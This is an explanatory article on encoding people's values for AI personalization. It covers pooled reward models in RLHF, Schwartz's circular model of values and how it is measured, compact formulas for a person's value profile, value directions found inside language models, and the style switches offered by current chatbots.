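# Representing human values as poles, continuous dimensions, or context-dependent mixtures for AI personalization

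## What it means to encode a person's values for an AI system

Personalizing an AI system means adjusting its answers to the person using it. To do this, the system needs a record of what the person wants, which could be a setting with two positions, a list of numbers, or a paragraph of text. The form in which this record is stored is the encoding of the person's values. A designer chooses the form before anyone uses the system, and that choice limits which differences between people the system can act on.

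Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on human preferences, keeps no record of each person's values. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. All the comparisons are pooled, and each answer gets the same score for every user.

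### One score for everybody

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, for a request x, depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

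The logistic function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shared reward model ends up scoring a formal and a casual answer about equally when one user prefers the formal answer and another prefers the casual one. Suppose the true reward gap between the formal and casual answers is +2 for the first user and −2 for the second, and both users contribute the same number of comparisons. The formal answer wins 88% of the first user's comparisons and 12% of the second's, which is half of the total. Only a gap of zero produces that result, so the shared model represents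 neither user's strong preference.

The pooled model's fit does not reveal that the two people disagree. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model can match a set of comparisons if and only if the odds of A beating B equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each answer. Such numbers always exist when there are only two answers, so the model fits the two people's pooled choices perfectly. The later stage of training does not recover the lost information either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the language model that standard RLHF aims to produce. Under that formula, two answers with equal scores keep the relative frequency they had before training.

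An uneven split is worse for the smaller side. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, considers a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats. If each annotator votes by preference, the pooled scores for the two kinds of answer differ by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4, which looks like a mild preference. Under the formula in Halpern and colleagues' survey, though, training multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 1.5 raised to the power β, where β sets how strongly training pushes toward high scores. With β at 10, a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would give direct answers about 98% of the time.

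When many voters compare many answers, the pooled score follows a voting rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, the most obvious example being the voter's identity. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly come from richer families and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so it learns to give less information about the grant. This helps most users slightly but does much more harm to poorer ones, who need the information to work out how to pay for college. It happens because Borda count depends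 on how often people prefer an answer, not on how much the answer matters to them. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling judgements about humanitarian aid, adds that a single reward fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

To tell disagreement from indifference, a system needs several choices from each person and has to know which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person contributes only one comparison, a population split evenly between strong opposing preferences produces the same data as one in which nobody cares. Collecting more votes of this kind does not help. Real data are close to this case. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point to Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its January 2024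 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Pooling works for the things people largely agree on. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a model of individual tastes to about 115,000 Arena votes and found that users valued accuracy most, although they differed widely in how much it mattered to them. They then simulated a service that picks among the answers of ten language models. Picking by the request alone beat the best single model in 54% of predicted comparisons, and picking by both the request and the user beat it in 65%. Both figures are predictions from the fitted model for language models of 2024 and 2025, and the higher one assumes that the service already knows each user's tastes. When the simulated service had to learn those tastes from 40 comparisons, it closed 58% of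 the gap in user benefit between the two ways of picking.

### Steering a model to one user

Research on pluralistic alignment tries to design AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of fitting one averaged set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. A steerably pluralistic model is given a request and an attribute, such as a culture, a philosophical school or a particular value, and produces an answer that faithfully reflects the attribute. Personalization is a case of steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it the same way. The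 attribute in this case is a single user's values.

For a reward model, steering means a third argument. Write $r(x, y, u)$ for the score of answer y to request x when u is the user's encoding. The Bradley-Terry formula keeps its shape:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,u) - r(x,B,u)\big)$$

If u holds "formal" for the first of the two users and "casual" for the second, the model can keep both gaps, +2 and −2, instead of averaging them. The hard part is then working out what u should hold for each person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) treats each person's true reward function as hidden and approximates it from that person's past comparisons, often only 5 to 15 of them. An encoding therefore has to be detailed enough to distinguish people but small enough to estimate from very little data.

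### Values, tastes and demographic labels

Much of what systems store about users isn't about their values. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) describes values as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals and apply across actions and situations. Honesty, for example, may matter to a person at work, in sports, in politics and with strangers. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose circular model of values is the most widely used, uses this breadth to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which he says usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations.

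Style preferences concern how an answer is written, such as its length, its warmth, and whether it uses tables. Ryan and colleagues distinguish what a model responds with from how it responds. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on the same distinction. It gives each simulated user a set of values drawn from the World Values Survey and, independently, a preferred style. When a user's values and preferred style favored different answers, the tested models tended to follow the style.

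The distinction is clear in principle but hard to recover from data. Someone who picks a short answer that advises caution may prefer short answers or may prefer caution, and a single choice doesn't show which. *VISTA* (2026), a method that infers values from survey questions, starts from the gap between knowing what a person values and knowing which of two responses they preferred. Some preferences also fit both categories. Gârbacea observes that a preference for answers that admit uncertainty may reflect epistemic humility, which is a value, though most systems would classify it as tone.

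Services often already know a person's age, country or religion, and may use these demographic labels as a shortcut to the person's values. The evidence on how well such labels predict values is mixed. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the survey answers of 93,000 people into statements and asked language models to predict which ones a given person would choose. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 55% right with no information about the person, 60% with demographics alone (31 statements), 61% with fifty of the person's own value statements and 63% with two hundred. Demographics therefore helped about as much as fifty value statements. But always guessing the worldwide majority answer scored 65%, so the comparison partly reflects how badly GPT-4o used either kind of information. A much smaller model, trained on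 the survey, reached almost 75% with two hundred value statements.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested demographics more broadly, on ratings of hate speech, toxicity and political opinion, among other things. Demographics improved predictions little except on the political survey, where party affiliation accounted for much of the improvement. Predictions from demographic labels alone are also identical for everyone who shares those labels, however good the model is. A system may even seem personalized when it is relying on links between labels and preferences. *APM* (2026), a test of style personalization, therefore assigns styles to user attributes at random, so that a model cannot score well by using stereotypes.

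### Five encodings

Five forms cover most of what designers have proposed for u:

- A switch records which of two named poles a user has chosen, such as concise or detailed. The style profiles in *EVALUESTEER* consist of four such switches.
- A weight vector lists how much each named objective counts for the user. The system usually multiplies the score on each objective by its weight and adds the results.
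- A value profile describes the person's values, either in free text (a written profile) or as a list of questionnaire scores (a scored profile).
- A user vector is a list of numbers without given names, which the system learns from the user's choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) counts several recent methods that store people in this way.
- A context-dependent mixture holds several components and changes their weights with the request. *AllotNet* is an example, with a set of readable "expert" vectors and a gate that weighs them according to the case at hand.

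### What an encoding cannot express

An encoding can fail to express people's values in two ways. It can give the same code to two people who would choose differently, or it can have no code for one person's pattern of choices. With the concise-or-detailed switch, a user who wants slightly fuller answers and a user who wants ten pages are both coded as "detailed", while a user who wants two lines for a fact and two pages for advice fits neither setting. In practice, the second failure leads to the first, because the system must give every user some code, and a person without a fitting one gets a code meant for someone else. Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap also warns that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe.

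These limits depend on both the code and the rule $r$ that reads it. In principle, a single number could express everything if $r$ used it as an index into a list of every possible person, but nobody builds $r$ that way. The limits of a weight vector, for instance, are the limits of using it to compute a weighted sum.

Two other faults look the same to a disappointed user but need different fixes. The system may have too little data to find an encoding that fits the user, even if one exists. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, have an average of 5.7 conversations each. Or the encoding may be right but the model may misuse it. When Ghate and colleagues gave reward models a full profile of about 200 value statements plus four on style, the best model picked the matching answer less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant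 statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. The test included only conversations that a strong model had judged perfectly under that second condition, so the 99% partly reflects how the conversations were selected. The drop is still real, and text as a format doesn't explain it, because the relevant statements were present in both conditions. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a similar weakness using pairs of answers that were equal in general quality and differed only in their fit to the user. Leading reward models had difficulty identifying the better fit.

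### Ana

Ana, an invented user, has been offered a better job abroad, but her father is sick. She asks an AI assistant whether to take the job or stay near him. We use four facts about her to test what an encoding can represent.

Ana rates both care and achievement very high. Schwartz's model treats these values as opposed, and an encoding that keeps only the balance between them gives her the same code as someone who is lukewarm about both. This makes strong opposing values look like indifference, as in the earlier example of the two users and their formal and casual answers.

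Ana will not trade honesty for anything. In a system that adds up scores, a large enough gain elsewhere can normally outweigh a small lie. The 2024 roadmap acknowledges that many philosophers think values cannot be traded off at all, and that most of machine learning is incompatible with their view. Ana's position is narrower than theirs. She can compare honesty with a better job, but she will always choose honesty, however good the job is.

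She puts achievement first at work and care first in family matters. If a system stores one fixed order of priorities for her, her choices about overtime and family visits give conflicting evidence about that order, and the averaging problem occurs again within a single person. Her present question, which involves a post abroad and a sick father, makes this harder because it concerns both work and family.

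Finally, she likes a moderate amount of bluntness. This is a preference about style, and it is on the list because a personal assistant has to get the manner right as well as the advice. If the assistant ranks answers by a score that always rises or always falls with bluntness, it will pick either the harshest answer or the most padded one.

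## The circular map of values in psychology

Calling Ana's care and ambition opposed requires a theory of how values relate, and many AI researchers use Schwartz's. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for instance, put survey questions to 106 language models and converted each model's answers into ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's basic values. Ten separate scores don't use his further claim that the values form a circle, so that a person who cares most about one value should care nearly as much about its neighbors and least about the values opposite. If that claim is right, a designer could describe someone's values with two or three numbers.

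### From a ranked list to a circle

In the 1970s the social psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a survey of 36 values. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025), which matches his items to Schwartz's values, describes the survey's two lists of 18. One list holds end states a person might hope for, such as equality or an exciting life. The other holds ways of behaving, such as being honest or helpful. Respondents rank each list by importance. A respondent who values ambition and helpfulness equally must still rank one above the other, and the ranking doesn't show how large the gap between them is.

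Schwartz started from Rokeach's items, but he asked people to rate values instead of ranking them, and he looked for rules that would explain which values go together. In 1992 he proposed ten values, each defined by the goal it serves. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into nineteen values. The table follows the order of the circle, so its first and last rows are neighbors on the circle.

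| Higher-order group | Value (1992) | Goal | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal, rules |
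| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Societal, personal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Resources, dominance |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Openness to change (borders self-enhancement) | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Action, thought |

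The 2012 version adds two values on the borders between groups. Humility lies between self-transcendence and conservation. Face, which means protecting one's public image, lies between power and security.

Schwartz arranges values in a circle because a single action often serves several values and works against others. Defying authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Values that the same actions tend to serve are neighbors, and values that conflict are far apart. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz also divides the circle in half in two other ways. The first division separates power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which concern outcomes for oneself, from the values that concern other people and institutions. The second crosses the first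 and separates growth from self-protection. Growth values, such as universalism and self-direction, matter most to people when they are free of anxiety, while self-protection values, such as security and power, protect people against threats.

Schwartz compares the values to the colors on a color wheel, which shade into one another. He described his division into ten values as arbitrary, and researchers can use two, four, ten or nineteen depending on how much detail they need. The theory specifies only the order of the values, and the distances between neighbors may differ, so two values drawn exactly opposite each other aren't necessarily the pair in strongest conflict.

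Broad categories hide some differences that matter to a personal assistant. In Schwartz's first questionnaire, honesty was one of five benevolence items, along with being helpful, forgiving, responsible and loyal. Honesty is the one value Ana refuses to trade, but it would make up only a fifth of her benevolence score.

### The questionnaire

That first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract words, such as "freedom", as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with less education, so Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes people by what matters to them without mentioning values. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used a short German version, gives a self-direction portrait that begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him". Respondents answer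 "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. Women get the same portraits with female pronouns.

The current version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. Its scale runs from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". Four of the six options express some similarity, because people tend to regard values as desirable and the scale needs its finest distinctions at that end. A value's score is the average of its three ratings. If Ana answers 6, 5 and 6 to the achievement portraits, she scores 5.67. Researchers usually then centre the score by subtracting her average over all 57 portraits. If that average is 4.4, her centred achievement score is 1.27. A system that imports older data has to check the direction of the scale, since 1 means "very much like me" in the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses.

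The questionnaire has only three items per value, which is few for measuring one person. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) evaluated it with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items for one value agree, and set a threshold of 0.60 for the narrow values. Fifteen of the nineteen values passed in at least 41 of the 49 groups, but achievement passed in only 27 and humility in four. Achievement averaged 0.60, which on the usual reading means that about 40% of the variation in people's scores is measurement noise. Most of that noise averages out when large groups are compared, but not when an assistant relies on one user's score, so Ana's 5.67 for achievement is less exact than it looks. The four higher-order groups combine many more items and average 0.84, which is a reason to use coarse categories when a designer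 has only one questionnaire per user.

### From correlations to a map

Evidence for the circle comes mostly from correlations across people. With ten values there are 45 pairs. The correlation for a pair is positive if people who rate one value highly tend to rate the other highly too, and negative if they tend to rate the other low. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns these 45 correlations into a map. A program places a point for each value on a plane, then moves the points until values with strong positive correlations lie close together and values with negative correlations lie far apart. The remaining mismatch between the distances and the correlations is called stress, and lower stress means a more accurate map. Researchers then check whether the points form a ring in the predicted order.

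Such maps are easy to overinterpret. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) point out in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* that researchers often judge them by eye, and they cite earlier work showing that MDS is biased toward circular pictures. A stricter test compares the correlations between values with the circumplex, a mathematical model that the psychologist Louis Guttman described in 1954. In this model, correlations fall steadily as the angle between two values grows to 180 degrees, then rise again around the other side. Guttman's strict version spaces the values equally, but Schwartz's theory needs only the quasi-circumplex, which allows unequal spacing. In both versions, opposite values must have the lowest correlation, but it can be zero or even positive, so a good fit doesn't prove that people who hold one value reject its opposite.

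### A formula for one person's values

The circle also suggests a short description of a single person. If value $i$ sits at angle $\theta_i$, its importance to the person is

$$v_i = a + A\cos(\theta_i - \varphi)$$

Here $a$ is the person's average rating, $\varphi$ is the angle at which importance peaks, and the amplitude $A$ is the height of the peak above the average. These three numbers determine the ratings of all ten values, which are evenly spaced 36 degrees apart. With an amplitude of 1, the value at the peak is rated 1 above the average and its neighbors 0.81 above. The next values around the circle differ from the average by 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81, and the value opposite the peak differs by −1.

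The same formula can be written with two axes instead of an angle:

$$v_i = a + x\cos\theta_i + y\sin\theta_i, \qquad x = A\cos\varphi, \quad y = A\sin\varphi$$

The circle can be turned so that $x$ and $y$ stand for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement and openness versus conservation. A designer could keep both numbers as a continuous encoding, or keep only their signs as two binary values, so Schwartz's model alone doesn't determine whether to store values as poles or as dimensions.

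The formula can be fitted to someone's ratings by adding up arrows drawn from the center toward each value, each as long as its rating. The total points toward the peak, and with ten evenly spaced values, the amplitude is a fifth of the total's length. If Ana rates benevolence and achievement 6 and everything else 4, the arrows for benevolence and achievement cancel because the two values are opposite each other on the circle. The other four opposite pairs cancel too. The amplitude is therefore zero, and the formula gives 4.4 for all ten values, just as it would for someone equally lukewarm about all of them.

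If Ana rated achievement 5 instead of 6, the arrows would add up to a short arrow pointing at benevolence. The fitted ratings would then run from 4.5 for benevolence down to 4.1 for achievement, so her second most important value would come out as her least important.

The formula can also lose information about people with a single peak, because its cosine wave has a fixed width. For someone who rates benevolence 6 and everything else 4, it gives 4.6 for benevolence and 4.5 for universalism and tradition, so one strong commitment looks like a mild preference for a third of the circle. Storing all ten scores avoids both problems. A compromise is to add a second wave that rises and falls twice around the circle, which requires storing two more numbers. For Ana, who rated benevolence and achievement 6, the second wave would raise the estimate for each to 5.2.

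The short formula loses less in practice when more people have profiles shaped like a single wave. If everyone did, with peaks spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two centred values would equal the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.81 for neighbors and −1 for opposites. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, scored the values that participants showed in their conversations. The average correlation fell steadily with distance around the circle, as Schwartz's theory predicts, but only from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposing ones. Measurement noise and everything else that a single wave leaves out must therefore account for most of the variation in those scores.

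### The circle across countries

Schwartz and his colleagues have tested the order of the values many times. For the 2012 refinement, they surveyed 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries, about two-thirds of them university students. They could distinguish the nineteen values statistically, and the MDS maps largely showed the predicted order. The order of some neighboring values is less certain than the diagram suggests. In earlier maps based on the PVQ, universalism and benevolence had swapped places in about half the samples.

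Schwartz and Cieciuch used a much larger sample of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 languages. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's own map to best match the pooled map and measured the resemblance on each of its two dimensions, counting a score above 0.90 out of a maximum of 1 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the horizontal dimension, which separates values focused on oneself from values focused on others. Only 40 matched on the vertical dimension, which separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the vertical dimension, with scores below 0.85.

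The largest independent check was less favorable. Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They grouped the tables by similarity into eight clusters and fitted the quasi-circumplex to each. Three clusters fitted well and adequately matched the predicted structure. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, note that two of the others clearly failed, including one made up of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. In both, the circle had collapsed toward a line, with universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security at one end and the five self-focused values at the other.

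To measure the collapse, Strack and Dobewall reanalyzed 98 samples from 33 countries, collected by the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2008. Their statistical model had the same three parts as the cosine formula: an overall tendency to agree with the portraits, an axis from personal to social focus, and an axis from growth to self-protection. The growth axis explained 22% of the variance in Austria's answers in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey's in 2008. It explained less than 5% in nine samples, which came from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The share it explained correlated at 0.76 with a country's socioeconomic development. The personal-social axis stayed stronger, explaining between 10% and 29%.

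In Turkey's 2008 sample, the two axes together explained 12% of the variance in the answers, and the general tendency to agree explained 32%. Encoding a Turkish respondent's values as an angle would therefore capture only a small part of that person's answers. Some of the remaining variance is noise in single items, which shrinks when researchers average several items per value. Samples with a strong tendency to agree also had a weak growth axis, so a habit of answering "like me" may have hidden part of the structure.

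These results conflict less than they seem to. Schwartz and Cieciuch's measure of resemblance ignores how long a dimension is, so a circle squashed into a thin ellipse can still score close to 1. Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine all passed their test on both dimensions, while Turkey failed on the vertical one. Their samples from these four countries were also small, with average ages between 21 and 25, whereas the European Social Survey samples whole populations. The groups that fell short in the 49-group study almost always did so on the dimension that Strack and Dobewall found to be weak. The order of the values seems to hold across countries, but the strength of the growth axis varies widely.

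Chinese data are similarly mixed. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports PVQ-RR results from 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The values formed a broadly circular arrangement, but some of the nineteen were out of their predicted places. The paper also describes earlier work in which five of six Chinese samples from the meta-analysis fitted the theory rather poorly, although a new survey of 10,652 students supported the circle. A designer can avoid assuming that the same map holds for every user by storing a separate score for each value instead of only an angle.

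### The circle within one person

All these maps describe how people differ. A circle could appear in a population even if few individuals had priorities that rise and fall smoothly around it. Personalization deals with individuals, so it needs a test that places each person on the map.

Unfolding provides one. Like MDS, it puts the values on a map as points, but it adds a point for every respondent. The more important a value is to a person, the closer the two points should be. Borg and Bardi (2016) explain the method in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* They convert each rating into a desired distance $\delta_{pv}$ between person $p$ and value $v$ by subtracting it from the top of the scale, so a 6 on a six-point scale means a distance of zero. The program then looks for the arrangement of points whose actual distances $d_{pv}$ minimize

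$$\text{Stress} = \sum_{p}\sum_{v}\left(\delta_{pv} - b\,d_{pv}\right)^2$$

where $b$ only sets the overall scale. Nothing in this formula tells the program to put the values on a circle, or in any particular order.

Earlier analyses had applied unfolding to five samples: 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. Borg and Bardi report that in each sample the values formed a circle with the people scattered inside it. This is better evidence for the theory than a map of correlations, because the program had to place each person near the values they rated highly.

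The ring is weaker evidence than it seems. If researchers subtract the ratings from a large constant instead of the top of the scale, all the desired distances become nearly equal. The program can then always fit them with a ring of values around a tight cluster of people, and stress falls toward zero whatever the respondents answered. The five analyses used centred ratings, and Borg and Bardi point out that the choice of constant is less clear for these, so they repeated the work with raw ratings. This map required a third dimension, but the values still formed a circle on a plane within it. A person's distance from the plane corresponded to their average rating. The three dimensions match the three numbers in the cosine formula, with the average $a$ measured off the plane and $x$ and $y$ measured on it.

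Borg and Bardi also argue that $a$ is worth keeping. Psychologists usually discard this average because they attribute it to how a person uses the scale, but a person who rates every value highly may be more guided by values in general. For Ana, keeping $a$ would at least record that she rates her values above the middle of the scale on average, but not which two stand out.

Unfolding, like the cosine formula, cannot represent her well. She should be close to both benevolence and achievement, but they lie on opposite sides of the circle, and no point on the plane is close to both. The program's best compromise is to place her near the center, at about the same distance from every value. However, she would add a lot to the stress, so a system that computed the misfit for each user could find the people whom the circle describes badly and store their full list of scores instead.

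### The circle inside language models

Language models learn from human writing, and some researchers have looked for the same circle inside them. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) searched for it in the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They collected a model's answers to thousands of real user queries and had another model mark which answers expressed a given value. They then subtracted the average activation for the other answers from the average for the marked ones, which gave a direction for that value. They did this separately for answers the model gave without special instructions and answers it gave after being told to prioritize the value, then extracted what the two directions had in common.

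This produced ten shared directions, one per value, in the 3,584-dimensional space of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Two components explained 72.5% of the variance among them, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions of equal length, so the value directions lie close to a plane. Values from the same higher-order group clustered together on that plane. When Han and colleagues fitted the arrangement to Schwartz's circle, the match was strong for the four groups, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 would be perfect), and better than chance for the ten individual values. The directions that separated instructed from uninstructed answers showed no circle, which suggests that the pattern comes from the values rather than the method.

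Adding one of these directions to the activations while the model answered the PVQ raised its score for that value, so the directions also affect what the model does. Still, the circle may partly reflect vocabulary. People write about benevolence and universalism in similar words, and a model that has learned this will store the two close together even if it doesn't weigh them against each other as a person would.

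In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied priorities instead of activations. They asked 35 people living in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements, covering all nineteen of Schwartz's values, into nine columns by importance. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so nobody could rate everything highly. The researchers identified three shared viewpoints in the sorts and named them Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. Each statement's rankings in the three viewpoints gave it a position in a three-dimensional space. Twelve language models then ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the researchers compared the resulting arrangements with the human one.

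The match was weak. The best score was 0.372, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on a scale where 1 means identical arrangements and 0 means no relation. Two of the Qwen models produced the same ranking every time, which left no variation to analyze.

This doesn't contradict the finding about internal directions, because the human reference was the three viewpoints and not Schwartz's circle. The human arrangement also reflects disagreement between 35 people, while a model's reflects random variation between repeated runs of the same system, and there is little reason to expect that variation to follow the lines along which people disagree. A simpler check in the same study casts more doubt on inferring values from a model's rankings. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.10 at the lower randomness setting and 0.30 at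 the higher one.

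## Values as a choice between two poles

Schwartz's circle places a person's values on two axes, one running from self-transcendence to self-enhancement and the other from openness to conservation. A two-pole representation records only which side of each axis the person falls on. This takes one bit per axis, the smallest possible encoding.

### The case for switches

People understand a two-option setting without instructions. Someone who picks "concise" can tell from the next answer whether the setting worked, and can find it again if the choice was a mistake. *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay by the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, reports that OpenAI's research found many people prefer simple, guided control to a long menu or open-ended options.

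Switches also work from the first conversation, because the user states a preference and the system doesn't have to infer it from a record of past choices. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) argues that stating preferences leaves people in control of how much personal data they reveal.

A pole gives developers a definite target. They can train a model to be concise, check whether its answers got shorter, and adjust that one setting without changing the others.

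### Personalized Soups

The approach goes back to Jang and colleagues, who chose three dimensions with two opposed preferences each. For expertise, an answer should suit either an elementary school student or only a PhD student in the field. For informativeness, it should be either concise or complete with all the background. For style, it should sound either like a funny close friend or unfriendly. Choosing one preference per dimension gives eight combinations. All three dimensions concern how an answer is written, and an ordinary adult reader fits neither pole of the expertise dimension.

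The researchers started from Tulu-7B, a small open language model, and 10,000 requests. GPT-4 stood in for human annotators: it received one preference at a time and chose which of two answers fitted it better. Reward models trained on these choices then guided the training of six separate language models, one per pole. To serve a user, the system takes the three models that match the user's switches and averages their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves:

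$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_{\text{simple}} + w_2\theta_{\text{concise}} + w_3\theta_{\text{friendly}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

With $k$ dimensions, developers train $2k$ models and can serve $2^k$ combinations without training a model on any combination, so ten dimensions would need 20 models for 1,024 combinations. The paper's main baseline, Prompted-MORL, is a single model that receives the user's three preferences in its prompt, but it has to be trained on every combination.

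A judge compared two methods' answers to the same request on each of the three dimensions, and the method that did better overall won. Jang and colleagues left out ties. Personalized Soups won by modest margins, averaging 55.23% of comparisons against five other methods with GPT-4 as the judge and 55.29% with 24 crowdworkers. Even against the original Tulu-7B, which had no information about the user's preferences, it won only about 60%.

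Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups to Prompted-MORL in 53.04% of comparisons, but crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL in 56.21%. In the crowdworkers' comparisons, Prompted-MORL won 86 and lost 67, with 87 ties, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The safest reading is that merging does about as well as training on every combination, with much less work when there are many preferences. When the researchers added a sassy and a sarcastic style, they had to train only two more models to cover 16 combinations, and GPT-4 preferred the merged models to a retrained Prompted-MORL in 59.06% of comparisons, again excluding ties.

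When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness alone, the model from standard RLHF did better than the personalized ones. The merged models also didn't always follow the preferences they were merged for. In one of the paper's examples, the model meant to be simple, informative and unfriendly answers whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, then cheerfully offers more help.

Later work has given switches a smaller role. *EVALUESTEER*, the benchmark by Ghate and colleagues, uses them only for style. Written instructions have also become a practical alternative. Putting the three preferences in Tulu-7B's prompt won only 45% of human comparisons on average, and Jang and colleagues concluded that models needed special training to combine preferences, but companies now use instructions for much the same purpose. Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) describes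 stored instructions for style, tone and formatting. Anthropic is removing the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets from its assistant Claude, and its help page *Styles are moving to skills* says users can describe the same behavior in their instructions.

### What today's chatbots let users set

Other companies still offer menus. The table draws on OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a second OpenAI page on personalities, pages from Microsoft (2025) and Amazon, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which describe a memory setting.

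| Setting | Choices | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT characteristics | More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis | Manner |
| ChatGPT personality | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical | Manner, though Candid promises honest feedback |
| Alexa+ style | Brief, Chill, Sweet, Sassy | Manner |
| Copilot "real talk" (withdrawn) | Available as a separate conversation style | Manner, and readiness to challenge the user |
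| Claude sensitive topics | On or off | Whether memory may include topics such as health or beliefs |

OpenAI added the ChatGPT characteristics in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI says a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. Copilot's real talk came closest to a value, because challenging assumptions changes what an assistant says as well as how it says it. Microsoft has since dropped it, telling Windows Latest (2026) that it was always meant as an experiment. The Claude setting concerns the storage of beliefs, not which beliefs the user holds.

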